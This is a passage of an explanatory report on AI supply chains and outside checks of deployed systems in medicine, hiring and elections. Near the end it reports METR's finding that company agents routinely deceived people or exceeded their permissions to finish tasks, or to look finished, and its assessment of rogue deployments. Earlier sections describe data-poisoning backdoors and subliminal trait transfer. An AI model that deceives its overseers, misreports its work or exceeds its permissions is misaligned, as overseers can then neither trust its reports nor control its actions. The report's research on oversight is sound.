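Permissive licences were kept from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, while each kind of licence with stricter obligations was kept less than 7% of the time. The contrast probably exaggerates how carefully people preserve permissive terms, because a programmer who puts the same permissive licence on everything will match a permissive dataset by accident. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, an earlier study with a different sample, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 35.5% of steps from model to application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones.

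Even a model with the correct licence label may lack the text that the licence requires. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95.8% of models labelled with common permissive licences lacked the full required text. This matters more for copyright than for patients, but it suggests that many developers treat the paperwork as a formality.

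Of the 232,270 chains, 62.3% included at least one item with no declared licence. The researchers counted vague labels such as "other" as undeclared, so the true figure may be somewhat lower. A more serious limitation is that they could trace only the 7.1% of models whose developers name their training datasets in the standard place on Hugging Face. An outsider who relied on those labels couldn't trace the data behind the other 92.9%.

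### A model under another name

One documented hidden dependency involved Cursor, the code editor that most programmers used in METR's first trial. In March 2026 its maker, Anysphere, launched a programming model called Composer 2. Anysphere didn't mention in the announcement that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that an independent developer found Kimi's name within hours in data that Cursor's software was sending over the internet. Anysphere confirmed the same day that it had used Kimi, and a co-founder said it had been a mistake not to disclose this.

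Anysphere had permission to use the model. Moonshot said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), that Cursor used Kimi through a third company, Fireworks AI, under a commercial agreement. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 and says the team chose it after comparing base models on tests of coding knowledge and other skills. At least three companies therefore knew which model Cursor had built on, but customers didn't.

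The discovery depended on luck. The developer who found the name noted that Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model, and Cursor soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well. If a company blocked it from the start, its customers might never find out.

It is less clear how much a customer can learn about risk from this fact. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. Nobody outside the company can say how much of Kimi's behaviour remained after that training. A bank with a policy on Chinese suppliers would need to know about the base model anyway, while a programmer who only cares whether the code works could test it directly. The next version, Composer 2.5, also started from Kimi. Such facts now appear in summaries of new models in the style of *The Batch*,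 among other places. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* names the base model but lists the data for Cursor's additional training as undisclosed.

### What the House investigation found

Composer 2 became one of three cases in a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China. In November the committees' Republican chairs reported that American companies already use Chinese open models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. They compared the models with network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The chairs argued that a model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower because a company can download it, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

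The best evidence for this comes from the companies' own answers. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each costing at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid or contracted with a Chinese developer, so an official who looked for Chinese AI in company accounts or trade statistics would miss both companies' use of it.

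Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is across the economy. The comparison with Huawei also fits some uses much better than others. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but said it could switch away from the models in most other uses almost immediately. The committees also accept that the risk of sending customers' data to China is much lower because the models run on American servers.

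The chairs also warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. Part of their evidence is in a classified annex, so the public can't judge how strong it is. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery supports the chairs and says companies will ignore security to cut costs. But a renamed American base model would be just as hard for a buyer to trace as a Chinese one.

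### What a part can carry without showing it

A buyer who knows every part of a product may still be unable to tell what those parts contain. One reason is that developers often train a model on text that another model wrote. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model trained on such text can pick up a trait of the model that wrote it, even if the text never mentions the trait. They called this *subliminal learning*.

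In a typical experiment, the researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone. When the animal was the owl, the student named it as its favourite about 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time after. An inspector who read the training data would have found only numbers. The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student had different base models, so the models a product was built from can matter in ways its training data doesn't reveal.

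Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The paper also describes how reliably the original researchers found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, using the company's own fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't reveal how that service works, so outsiders can't easily check whether LoRA explains those results. A fondness for owls is harmless, but Cloud and colleagues found that some harmful behaviour could spread the same way.

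The second experiment concerns data poisoning, which Google gave as its main reason for not listing its training data. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They found that 250 poisoned documents compromised all of them to a similar degree, even though the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

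The planted documents made up far less than 0.001% of the largest models' data. A reviewer who read a random sample of 10,000 documents would almost certainly see none of them. An accurate list of data sources wouldn't reveal them either, because the listed websites could be respectable. Ordinary tests might also miss the backdoor that such documents can create.

The finding has limits. In the main experiments, the backdoor only made the model write gibberish, and more harmful behaviour may be harder to plant. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion weights, roughly 80 times as many as the largest model Souly and colleagues tested, and the pattern may not hold at that size. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that sensitivity to poisoning depended on a model's size and how far along it was in training. It studied other kinds of poisoning and measured poisoned text as a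 share of the training data, not as a number of documents, so it qualifies the earlier result but doesn't contradict it. Developers also filter their data, which may stop some attacks that worked in the laboratory.

### When many products make the same mistake

When products share a model, the average number of mistakes may stay the same, but the mistakes happen together.

Suppose the hospital buys a second assistant to catch the first one's omissions, and each misses 2% of the important facts in patients' notes. Out of 10,000 important facts, the first assistant misses 200. If the second one's mistakes are unrelated, it misses 2% of those 200, so four facts are missed by both. If the two products run on the same model and make identical mistakes, all 200 are missed by both. If the second assistant misses 30% of the facts that the first one missed, 60 are missed by both, which is 15 times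 as many as if their mistakes were unrelated. Each assistant's error rate is 2% in all three cases, so the vendors' test results would not reveal how many mistakes the two share.

Assistants at different hospitals can also fail together if they share a model. Suppose ten hospitals each use an assistant with a 1% chance of a faulty update in any month. If the ten models are unrelated, the chance that at least one hospital has a problem is about 10%, but there is practically no chance that all ten do. If the hospitals share one model, the chance of any problem falls to 1%. A problem would then affect all ten hospitals at the same time, so none could help the others, though one repair would also fix all ten assistants.

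Different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models that chose at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

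Some of that agreement is unsurprising, because certain wrong answers tempt people too. The 60% also can't be compared with the 30% in the hospital example, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong and leaves out those that only one got wrong. But Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models from the same company or with the same design. They also found that larger, more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed. This may be because leading developers train on much the same text. It could also be because some test questions have a wrong official answer, in which case good models would agree because they are right. If shared training text accounts for most of the effect, buying from a second company will protect buyers less than most of them expect.

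### What an inventory could and couldn't fix

The House chairs propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product and where they came from. Software companies already use similar lists for ordinary code, and two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have versions for models and datasets. But Jewitt and colleagues point out that these standards depend on licence information, which their audits show is often missing or unreliable. A program that filled in the list from Hugging Face's labels would leave the training data blank for more than nine models in ten.

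An accurate inventory would still solve some problems. Anysphere's customers would have learned about Kimi on the first day. If researchers found a dangerous fault in a base model, every buyer could check whether their products used that model. The inventory would need to list each model's exact version and be updated whenever that changed, and someone would need the power to punish false entries. A vendor that considers its choice of model a trade secret could give the inventory to a regulator in confidence, though the hospital would then have to rely on the regulator to warn it.

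Provenance records also show who changed each part and when. If a company digitally signs a model, a buyer can confirm that nobody has altered the file since. This protects against tampering on the way to the buyer, but not against documents planted in the training data before training began. Recording which model wrote the training data would help too, because subliminal learning seems to depend on a shared base model.

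An inventory of a system's parts doesn't describe how they behave together. Even if the list for the hospital's assistant were complete and correct, the old bleeding episode would still be missing from the summary. If the hospital bought a second assistant, the inventory could show that both use the same model, but not how many mistakes they share. The hospital could measure that without the vendors' help by taking the omissions its doctors have already found in the first assistant's summaries and counting how many the second one also missed.

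## Checks of deployed systems in medicine, hiring and elections

The hospital can count its assistants' mistakes because it holds the patients' records. Researchers at several real hospitals have likewise used patient records to check an AI product already in use across the United States. Other groups have tried to check hiring software and chatbots, but they had much less information.

### A sepsis warning that missed most cases

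Sepsis occurs when the body's extreme reaction to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites studies in which each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in deaths, so an early warning could save many lives. In 2018 the medical records company Epic released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from information already in their record, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

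Epic's fact sheet put the accuracy of its sepsis prediction model at 76% to 83%, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. These figures measure the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it, usually called the AUROC. Random guessing would get 50%.

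In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. According to a summary by NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. These figures imply that only about one alert in eight concerned a patient with sepsis. The alerts also added little to what doctors already knew. Cases that the model flagged and a clinician had missed made up just 7% of all sepsis cases, a figure also reported in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

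One of the Michigan researchers says in IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a university news release, that they and Epic defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. Epic hadn't miscalculated, but it had used billing codes, while the researchers used diagnostic criteria from federal health agencies. A billing code shows that staff recognised sepsis at some point in the stay, but gives little indication of when. A model can therefore score well against billing codes by reacting to things doctors do once they already suspect an infection. Epic's model used antibiotics as an input, and an alert that comes after the antibiotics is too late to be much use.

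The first version of Epic's model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs much like the apartment formula in the pricing experiments, so the problem did not come from the complexity of machine learning. Epic kept the details private, but the bigger obstacle was a public number that hospitals could easily misread. Any hospital with the model and its own records could have found the problem, yet a large independent study took about three years to appear.

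### What changed in the second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It is trained on a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and hospitals can tune it to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four health systems, with the old version running in the background for comparison.

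This time, independent tests supported the developer's figures. Two Epic employees told the researchers in an online meeting that the company's own tests had given AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. The independent results ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth, a public hospital in Cleveland. The old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients.

Most sepsis alerts can be false even when a model has a good AUROC, because sepsis is uncommon. Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60% of cases. Among 1,000 Michigan patients, about 41 had sepsis and the model flagged 25 of them. It also flagged 17% of the other 959, or about 163 people, so only 13% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. At the best site, the figure was 26%.

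The score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients than it expected. The AUROC also depends on whether researchers judge each stay as a whole or every score the model produced during the stay. Neither method is wrong, but a vendor can quote the higher result. Switching from the first method to the second lowered Michigan's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.72 and MetroHealth's from 0.92 to 0.83.

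The study probably overstates the model's performance somewhat. Doctors could see the alerts, which may have prompted them to order cultures and antibiotics, and these were part of the researchers' definition of sepsis. Sepsis rates didn't rise after the switch, so this effect can't have been large. The researchers also excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The study also didn't test whether the alerts save lives.

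In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 were still using the old one. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the old version's AUROC in outside checks has ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital still using the old version can't tell from those checks where in that range its own results fall.

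### The public evidence on cleared medical devices

Regulators do not always catch such problems before a product goes on sale. The FDA authorised its first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, from another company, only in April 2024, about six years after Epic's model came out. There is little public evidence even for AI devices that the agency has reviewed.

Most of these devices reach the market when the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which often requires no new clinical trial. The FDA then publishes a summary. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), by John Lin and colleagues, reviewed the summaries for 691 AI devices cleared up to 2023. Almost half didn't describe the design of the device's study, and 95.5% gave no demographic information about the patients. Six devices had data from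 randomised trials, and only three summaries reported patient outcomes.

*Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices*, from 2025, scored 1,012 device summaries on whether they reported 17 kinds of information. The average score was 3.3. More than half of the summaries gave no measure of performance. Those written after the FDA and its partners issued guidelines in 2021 scored, on average, less than one point higher than earlier ones.

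Both reviews cover only what the public can read, and the FDA's reviewers may have seen much more. Many of the devices also analyse medical images, which a radiologist can look at independently. The reviews therefore don't show that the devices are unsafe. But a buyer reading a summary with no patient outcomes can't tell whether the maker has outcome data that the summary omits or nobody followed the patients. The second seems more likely for most devices, since clearance rarely depends on outcome data.

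### New York's law on hiring software

Job applicants have no records like the hospital's. They see a rejection and usually don't learn whether a program contributed to it. New York City tried to change this with Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. Employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. They must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates that they use the tool.

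The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If the tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the *impact ratio* for women is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required audits and notices to candidates. The investigators found audits for 18 employers and notices for 13.

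An employer without an audit may be obeying the law or breaking it, so the numbers can't show that over 95% of the employers were breaking it. Wright and colleagues call this result "null compliance". Some of these employers may not use such tools. Others may use one that falls outside the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if employers rely on its output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule human judgement. An employer whose recruiters "also consider" the score can decide that it is exempt, and it doesn't have to tell anyone.

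The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all of them showed impact ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may have ratios that high, or employers with worse results may have stopped using the tool or decided that the law didn't apply to them. An outsider would need the unpublished audits to find out.

Unlike the students, the city could have demanded answers, but it made little effort to do so. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office published a review of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. Operators at the city's helpline misdirected 75% of the test calls made by the comptroller's staff. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same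 companies.

Part of that gap must come from how carefully each side looked, so better enforcement would help. But enforcement that relies on complaints will keep missing most violations, because applicants can't complain about a tool they never learn about.

### Chatbots and the 2026 midterms

Anyone can ask a chatbot when the polls close and compare its answer with the state's official website. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, several groups did this on a large scale.

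Eight days before the election, Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported results from one of the largest of these tests. The nonprofit had a research firm ask seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search summaries, common questions about 63 close races. The questions came from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers to these questions had such an error, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. When questions were asked in Spanish, 32% of attempts produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14%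 for the same questions in English.

NPR reported the companies' responses in November. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic objected to the method, saying that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used Claude's developer interface. The nonprofit replied that its results on the web were similar.

A developer interface, or API, lets a program send questions straight to a model, and the hospital's vendor uses this same route. Researchers like the API because they can ask thousands of questions automatically, but a company's own website may add things that the API leaves out. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes some of these for Claude.ai, including standing instructions on political neutrality and a banner that sends people with voting questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service. Claude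 can also search the web, and it did so for 92% to 95% of Anthropic's test questions about the midterms, depending on the model.

For *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, Angwin, Nelson and Palta (2024) had election officials and other experts rate 130 answers obtained from AI models through APIs. In 51% of cases, a majority of raters judged the answer inaccurate. Meta called the analysis "meaningless" because the public would use a different product. But many apps and websites run on these APIs, as Angwin and colleagues pointed out, so voters may use them without knowing, and an API test is the right test for those voters.

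Of the missing safeguards, web search would matter much more than the banner, because election rules change after a model's training ends. A banner directs the voter to a better source but doesn't correct the chatbot's answer, so a grader who marks only the answer would give the same mark with or without it. But the lack of web search is unlikely to explain all of Claude's errors. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six chatbots in June with web search turned on, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave a complete and accurate answer to only 64% of the English questions, compared with 89% for GPT-5.5. The study asked each question once. It also deliberately chose ten states where the rules had changed or were in dispute, so these rates are probably worse than the national average.

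States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries as voters see them. It found errors in 8.2% and 6.9% of answers in autumn 2025, and no errors in 402 answers in early 2026. The table compares the tests.

| Test | Date | How the testers reached the AI | Wrong or outdated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angwin and colleagues | January 2024 | APIs | 51% |
| States United, first round | September–October 2025 | Consumer products | 8.2% (ChatGPT), 6.9% (Google) |
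| States United, second round | January–February 2026 | Consumer products | 0% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | APIs for five chatbots, website for Meta's | 12% (English questions) |
| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner | October 2026 | APIs for at least part of the test | 13.9% |

The tests of consumer products found fewer errors, which is consistent with the companies' objection. However, the tests also differed in their models, questions, states and standards for what counted as an error, and any of these differences could explain the gap. Finding no errors in 402 answers is still compatible with an error rate of about 0.7%, by the 3/n rule. Many of Google's answers also contained no claims that could be wrong. Partway through the study, Google began replacing its written summaries with lists of links.

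The clearest way to settle the dispute would be to submit the same questions to the API and the website on the same day and publish both sets of answers. This is slow because someone may have to type the questions by hand, as de la Fuente and colleagues did 400 times for Meta's chatbot. Companies could make the comparison unnecessary by stating exactly which safeguards run on which interface, or by giving researchers an API that matches the public product. Until they do, a company can answer almost any bad result by saying that the safeguards may have been off, and outsiders can't tell whether that affected the result.

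Checking a chatbot's answer against its source won't reveal an error if the source contains the same error. On October 20, two weeks before the election, a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had been inventing its survey results. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) found Wedgewood's numbers in 869 of the answers already collected, covering 15 of the 63 races. None of those answers cited Wedgewood's own website. The numbers had mostly come through sites that collect polls from many firms, so a voter who followed the link would have found a respectable page that agreed with the chatbot.

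Testing the chatbots would not have exposed this hidden dependency. FiftyPlusOne, one of the sites that had published the polls, caught Wedgewood by examining the firm's raw data. Copilot repeated the false figures in 298 answers and Gemini in only 13, so the products evidently differ in how they choose or use sources, though the reason isn't clear from the counts.

### Where errors are easier to establish

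Voting rules are the easiest of these subjects to check, because the state publishes the correct answer and anyone can ask an AI system the question. Graders still have to decide when a true answer is too incomplete to be safe. De la Fuente and colleagues judged 16% of English answers to be true but unsafely incomplete, more than were wrong or outdated.

Sepsis predictions are harder to check. The hospital eventually learns what happened to the patient, but only people with access to the records can use that information, and they must first agree on what counts as sepsis and when it began. They can then calculate how many cases a model missed and how many of its alerts were false.

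Checking hiring tools is much harder still. Nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have been good at the job, so the tool's worst mistakes go unrecorded. An impact ratio avoids this problem by comparing groups' selection rates, but it can't show whether the tool picks the right people. A program that chose applicants at random would get a ratio close to 1. Researchers can send in applications that differ only in a name or an age, much as Le Merrer and Trédan proposed for loans, but each employer may set up the same tool differently, so results from one may not apply to another.

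Like the hiring tools, the summarising assistant is hard to check, even though it is used in medicine. A hospital records whether a patient bled during surgery, but not whether a better summary would have led the doctor to prepare differently.

### Systems that nobody has checked

These studies can't be averaged into an error rate for AI products in general, because researchers choose systems that are popular, that they suspect of having problems, or that they happen to have data on. Popular systems are more likely to matter, suspect ones are more likely to fail, and choosing by available data favours well-run places. All four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study tuned the model to their own patients and had staff who could evaluate it. Wong and colleagues say they can't comment on how the model performs without tuning.

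A good result at one site also may not hold at another. The same product, tuned the same way, had an AUROC ten points higher in Cleveland than at Michigan, a wider gap than the one between Epic's highest and lowest figures.

Many hospitals don't do their own checks. In a national survey that Paige Nong and colleagues published in 2025, 65% of American hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested their models' accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested for bias. These figures rely on hospitals' own accounts and don't include the test results, so some hospitals may have found problems that no other hospital knows about.

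## What regulators and independent evaluators are allowed to see

Hospitals can decide for themselves whether to check the AI they buy. British banks and insurers also have regulators who ask what they know about the AI they buy. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have surveyed these firms four times, most recently for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026).

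### What financial firms told their regulators

About 100 firms completed the 2026 survey. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times. Only 24% of firms said they deeply understood these third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on vendors' assurances.

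The 24% figure is probably too high. Firms were describing themselves to their own supervisors, so they had a reason to sound competent, and people tend to overrate their understanding. Even a random sample of 100 firms would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

It is hard to say whether things are getting worse. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that nearly half of the firms using AI in the 2024 survey had only a partial understanding of it. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that third parties supplied a third of all AI uses, while Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) covers only "high-materiality" systems. These two figures don't show that dependence has grown, because the 2024 figure also includes trivial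 uses.

A bank can use a model safely without understanding it deeply, as long as it tests the results. The 81% is therefore more worrying than the 24%, because a bank that relies mainly on the vendor's claims may have little evidence of its own.

Regulators also learned from the survey that three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, which no single bank could have worked out. A faulty update at one of these suppliers could therefore hit many firms at once. 凤凰网 reports that 80% of firms used AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year.

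A regulator that surveys banks learns only what the banks know, and has to question their suppliers about anything else. British financial regulators have had some power to question suppliers since 2025, but only those that the Treasury designates as critical to the financial system.

### What the law makes developers reveal

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required anyone who offers a new general-purpose model (roughly, a foundation model) to document how they trained and tested it. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand this documentation. Companies that build products on the model get a version written for them, and the public gets a summary of the training data. For large developers, the Commission's template for this summary includes a list of the websites that supplied the most data (the top 10%). So the EU has partly overruled Google's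 argument that listing its sources would help attackers.

The Act places extra duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations does. Developers must test these models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, including its source code, and to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue.

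California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks and what part outside evaluators played. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. This last requirement could be the most valuable part of the law, because the employees who spoke to Axios were most worried about models that their companies hadn't released.

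New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to resemble California's law, is due to take effect in January 2027. The table compares the three laws' rules on incidents.

| Law | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Who receives the report | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | European AI Office | No general duty to publish |
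| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | State Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report from that office |

Most of this information goes to governments, so the laws give officials much more insight into companies than they give everyone else. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law. Companies can also remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they must describe the kind of information they removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years.

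The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. California's list includes a model escaping its developer's control only if someone dies or is injured. It includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer is the first to judge whether the risk is materially higher, and officials can't easily question that judgement if they never receive a report.

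None of these laws would do much for the invented hospital. If a patient bled to death after the assistant left out the old episode, one death would almost certainly be too few for California's law to apply. In Europe, the model's developer might have to report the death, but only if it heard about it through the vendor.

### Where governments rely on cooperation

Federal rules in the United States are much looser. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited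 the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The Information (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that by early November the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. The government could easily defend withholding the details of a test for biological weapons, because publishing them could help people cheat on the test or misuse it. Secrecy about which kinds of risk the government tests for and who decides whether a model passes is much harder to defend. Without this information, a buyer can't tell whether a model's release means that officials found it safe, found it tolerable or never examined it.

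The framework also doesn't replace outside audits. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, by the advocacy group Secure AI Now, pointed out in May that no federal framework required companies to accept independent assessments of the risks from their internal models. This framework is voluntary and applies to models on their way to release, so it doesn't create that requirement.

The Federal Trade Commission has more power to compel answers, because it can investigate any company it suspects of unfair or deceptive practices. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the agency sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026). Such an investigation can uncover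 facts that companies would not disclose in a survey or voluntary report. But the FTC generally keeps what it collects confidential unless it brings a case, and the legal question is whether a company misled or unfairly harmed consumers. A company that described a dangerous model honestly could have little to fear from a deception claim.

Britain also depends on developers' goodwill, because no British law obliges them to submit a model for testing. The government said in a written answer on 3 December (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026) that its AI Security Institute has strong relationships with developers and still tests the most capable models before deployment. After the Hugging Face attack, the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to the minister for AI to ask what reporting requirements exist for such incidents and whether voluntary commitments are still enough (House of Commons,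 *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

### Who would read what companies hand over

Regulators publish little about how many of their staff could evaluate a frontier model. The European Commission expected its AI Office to employ about 140 people when it set up the office in 2024, but that number included lawyers, economists and administrators. The office also gets technical help from METR, the evaluator that ran the trials of programmers' speed. Employees of American AI companies seem to think their government is unprepared. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees asked the government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research.

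METR needed the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for just over eleven weeks to estimate how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 28 weeks of one person's work for one question at one company. A regulator investigating five such questions at each of five companies, twice a year, would need about 30 full-time people.

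Thirty people is a small staff for a government, but it is hard to find 30 who can tell whether a company's internal data supports its conclusions, because the companies want to hire the same people. Even an expert staff needs an enthusiastic leader, as New York City's weak enforcement of its much simpler hiring-software law showed.

### What four companies let METR see

METR has no legal power to enter a company, so it depends on what companies agree to show it. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to show it quite a lot. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assesses the agents these companies used internally between 16 February and 16 March.

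Each of the four companies gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw reasoning that the model writes before it answers, and shared private information on how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company. After the companies decided which private facts METR could publish, METR wrote a public report on all four.

METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change within months as models improved.

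METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to look as if they had finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. Some of METR's evidence came from incidents that companies had reported to it privately. An outsider with access only to the public models could have observed some of the deception and permission violations, but could say very little about whether any agent had acted egregiously to gain long-term power.

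METR is unusually frank about what the companies got in return. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. Companies could also remove or anonymise any private fact about themselves, and METR disclosed that they had done so only if it thought the fact was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It admits that its need for good relationships with companies influenced these decisions.

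The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR calls a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. They still had the stronger position, because METR could have lost its access if it had pushed too hard, while a company that withdrew would have lost only some goodwill, or perhaps none if no one found out.

METR takes no payment for this work, although companies have given it free access and computing credits. Not being paid removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but there is still the tension Thompson saw between an overseer's independence and its inside knowledge.

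### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of that speed came from AI itself. The answer is directly relevant to the dispute between Christiano and Narayanan over how suddenly AI could advance.

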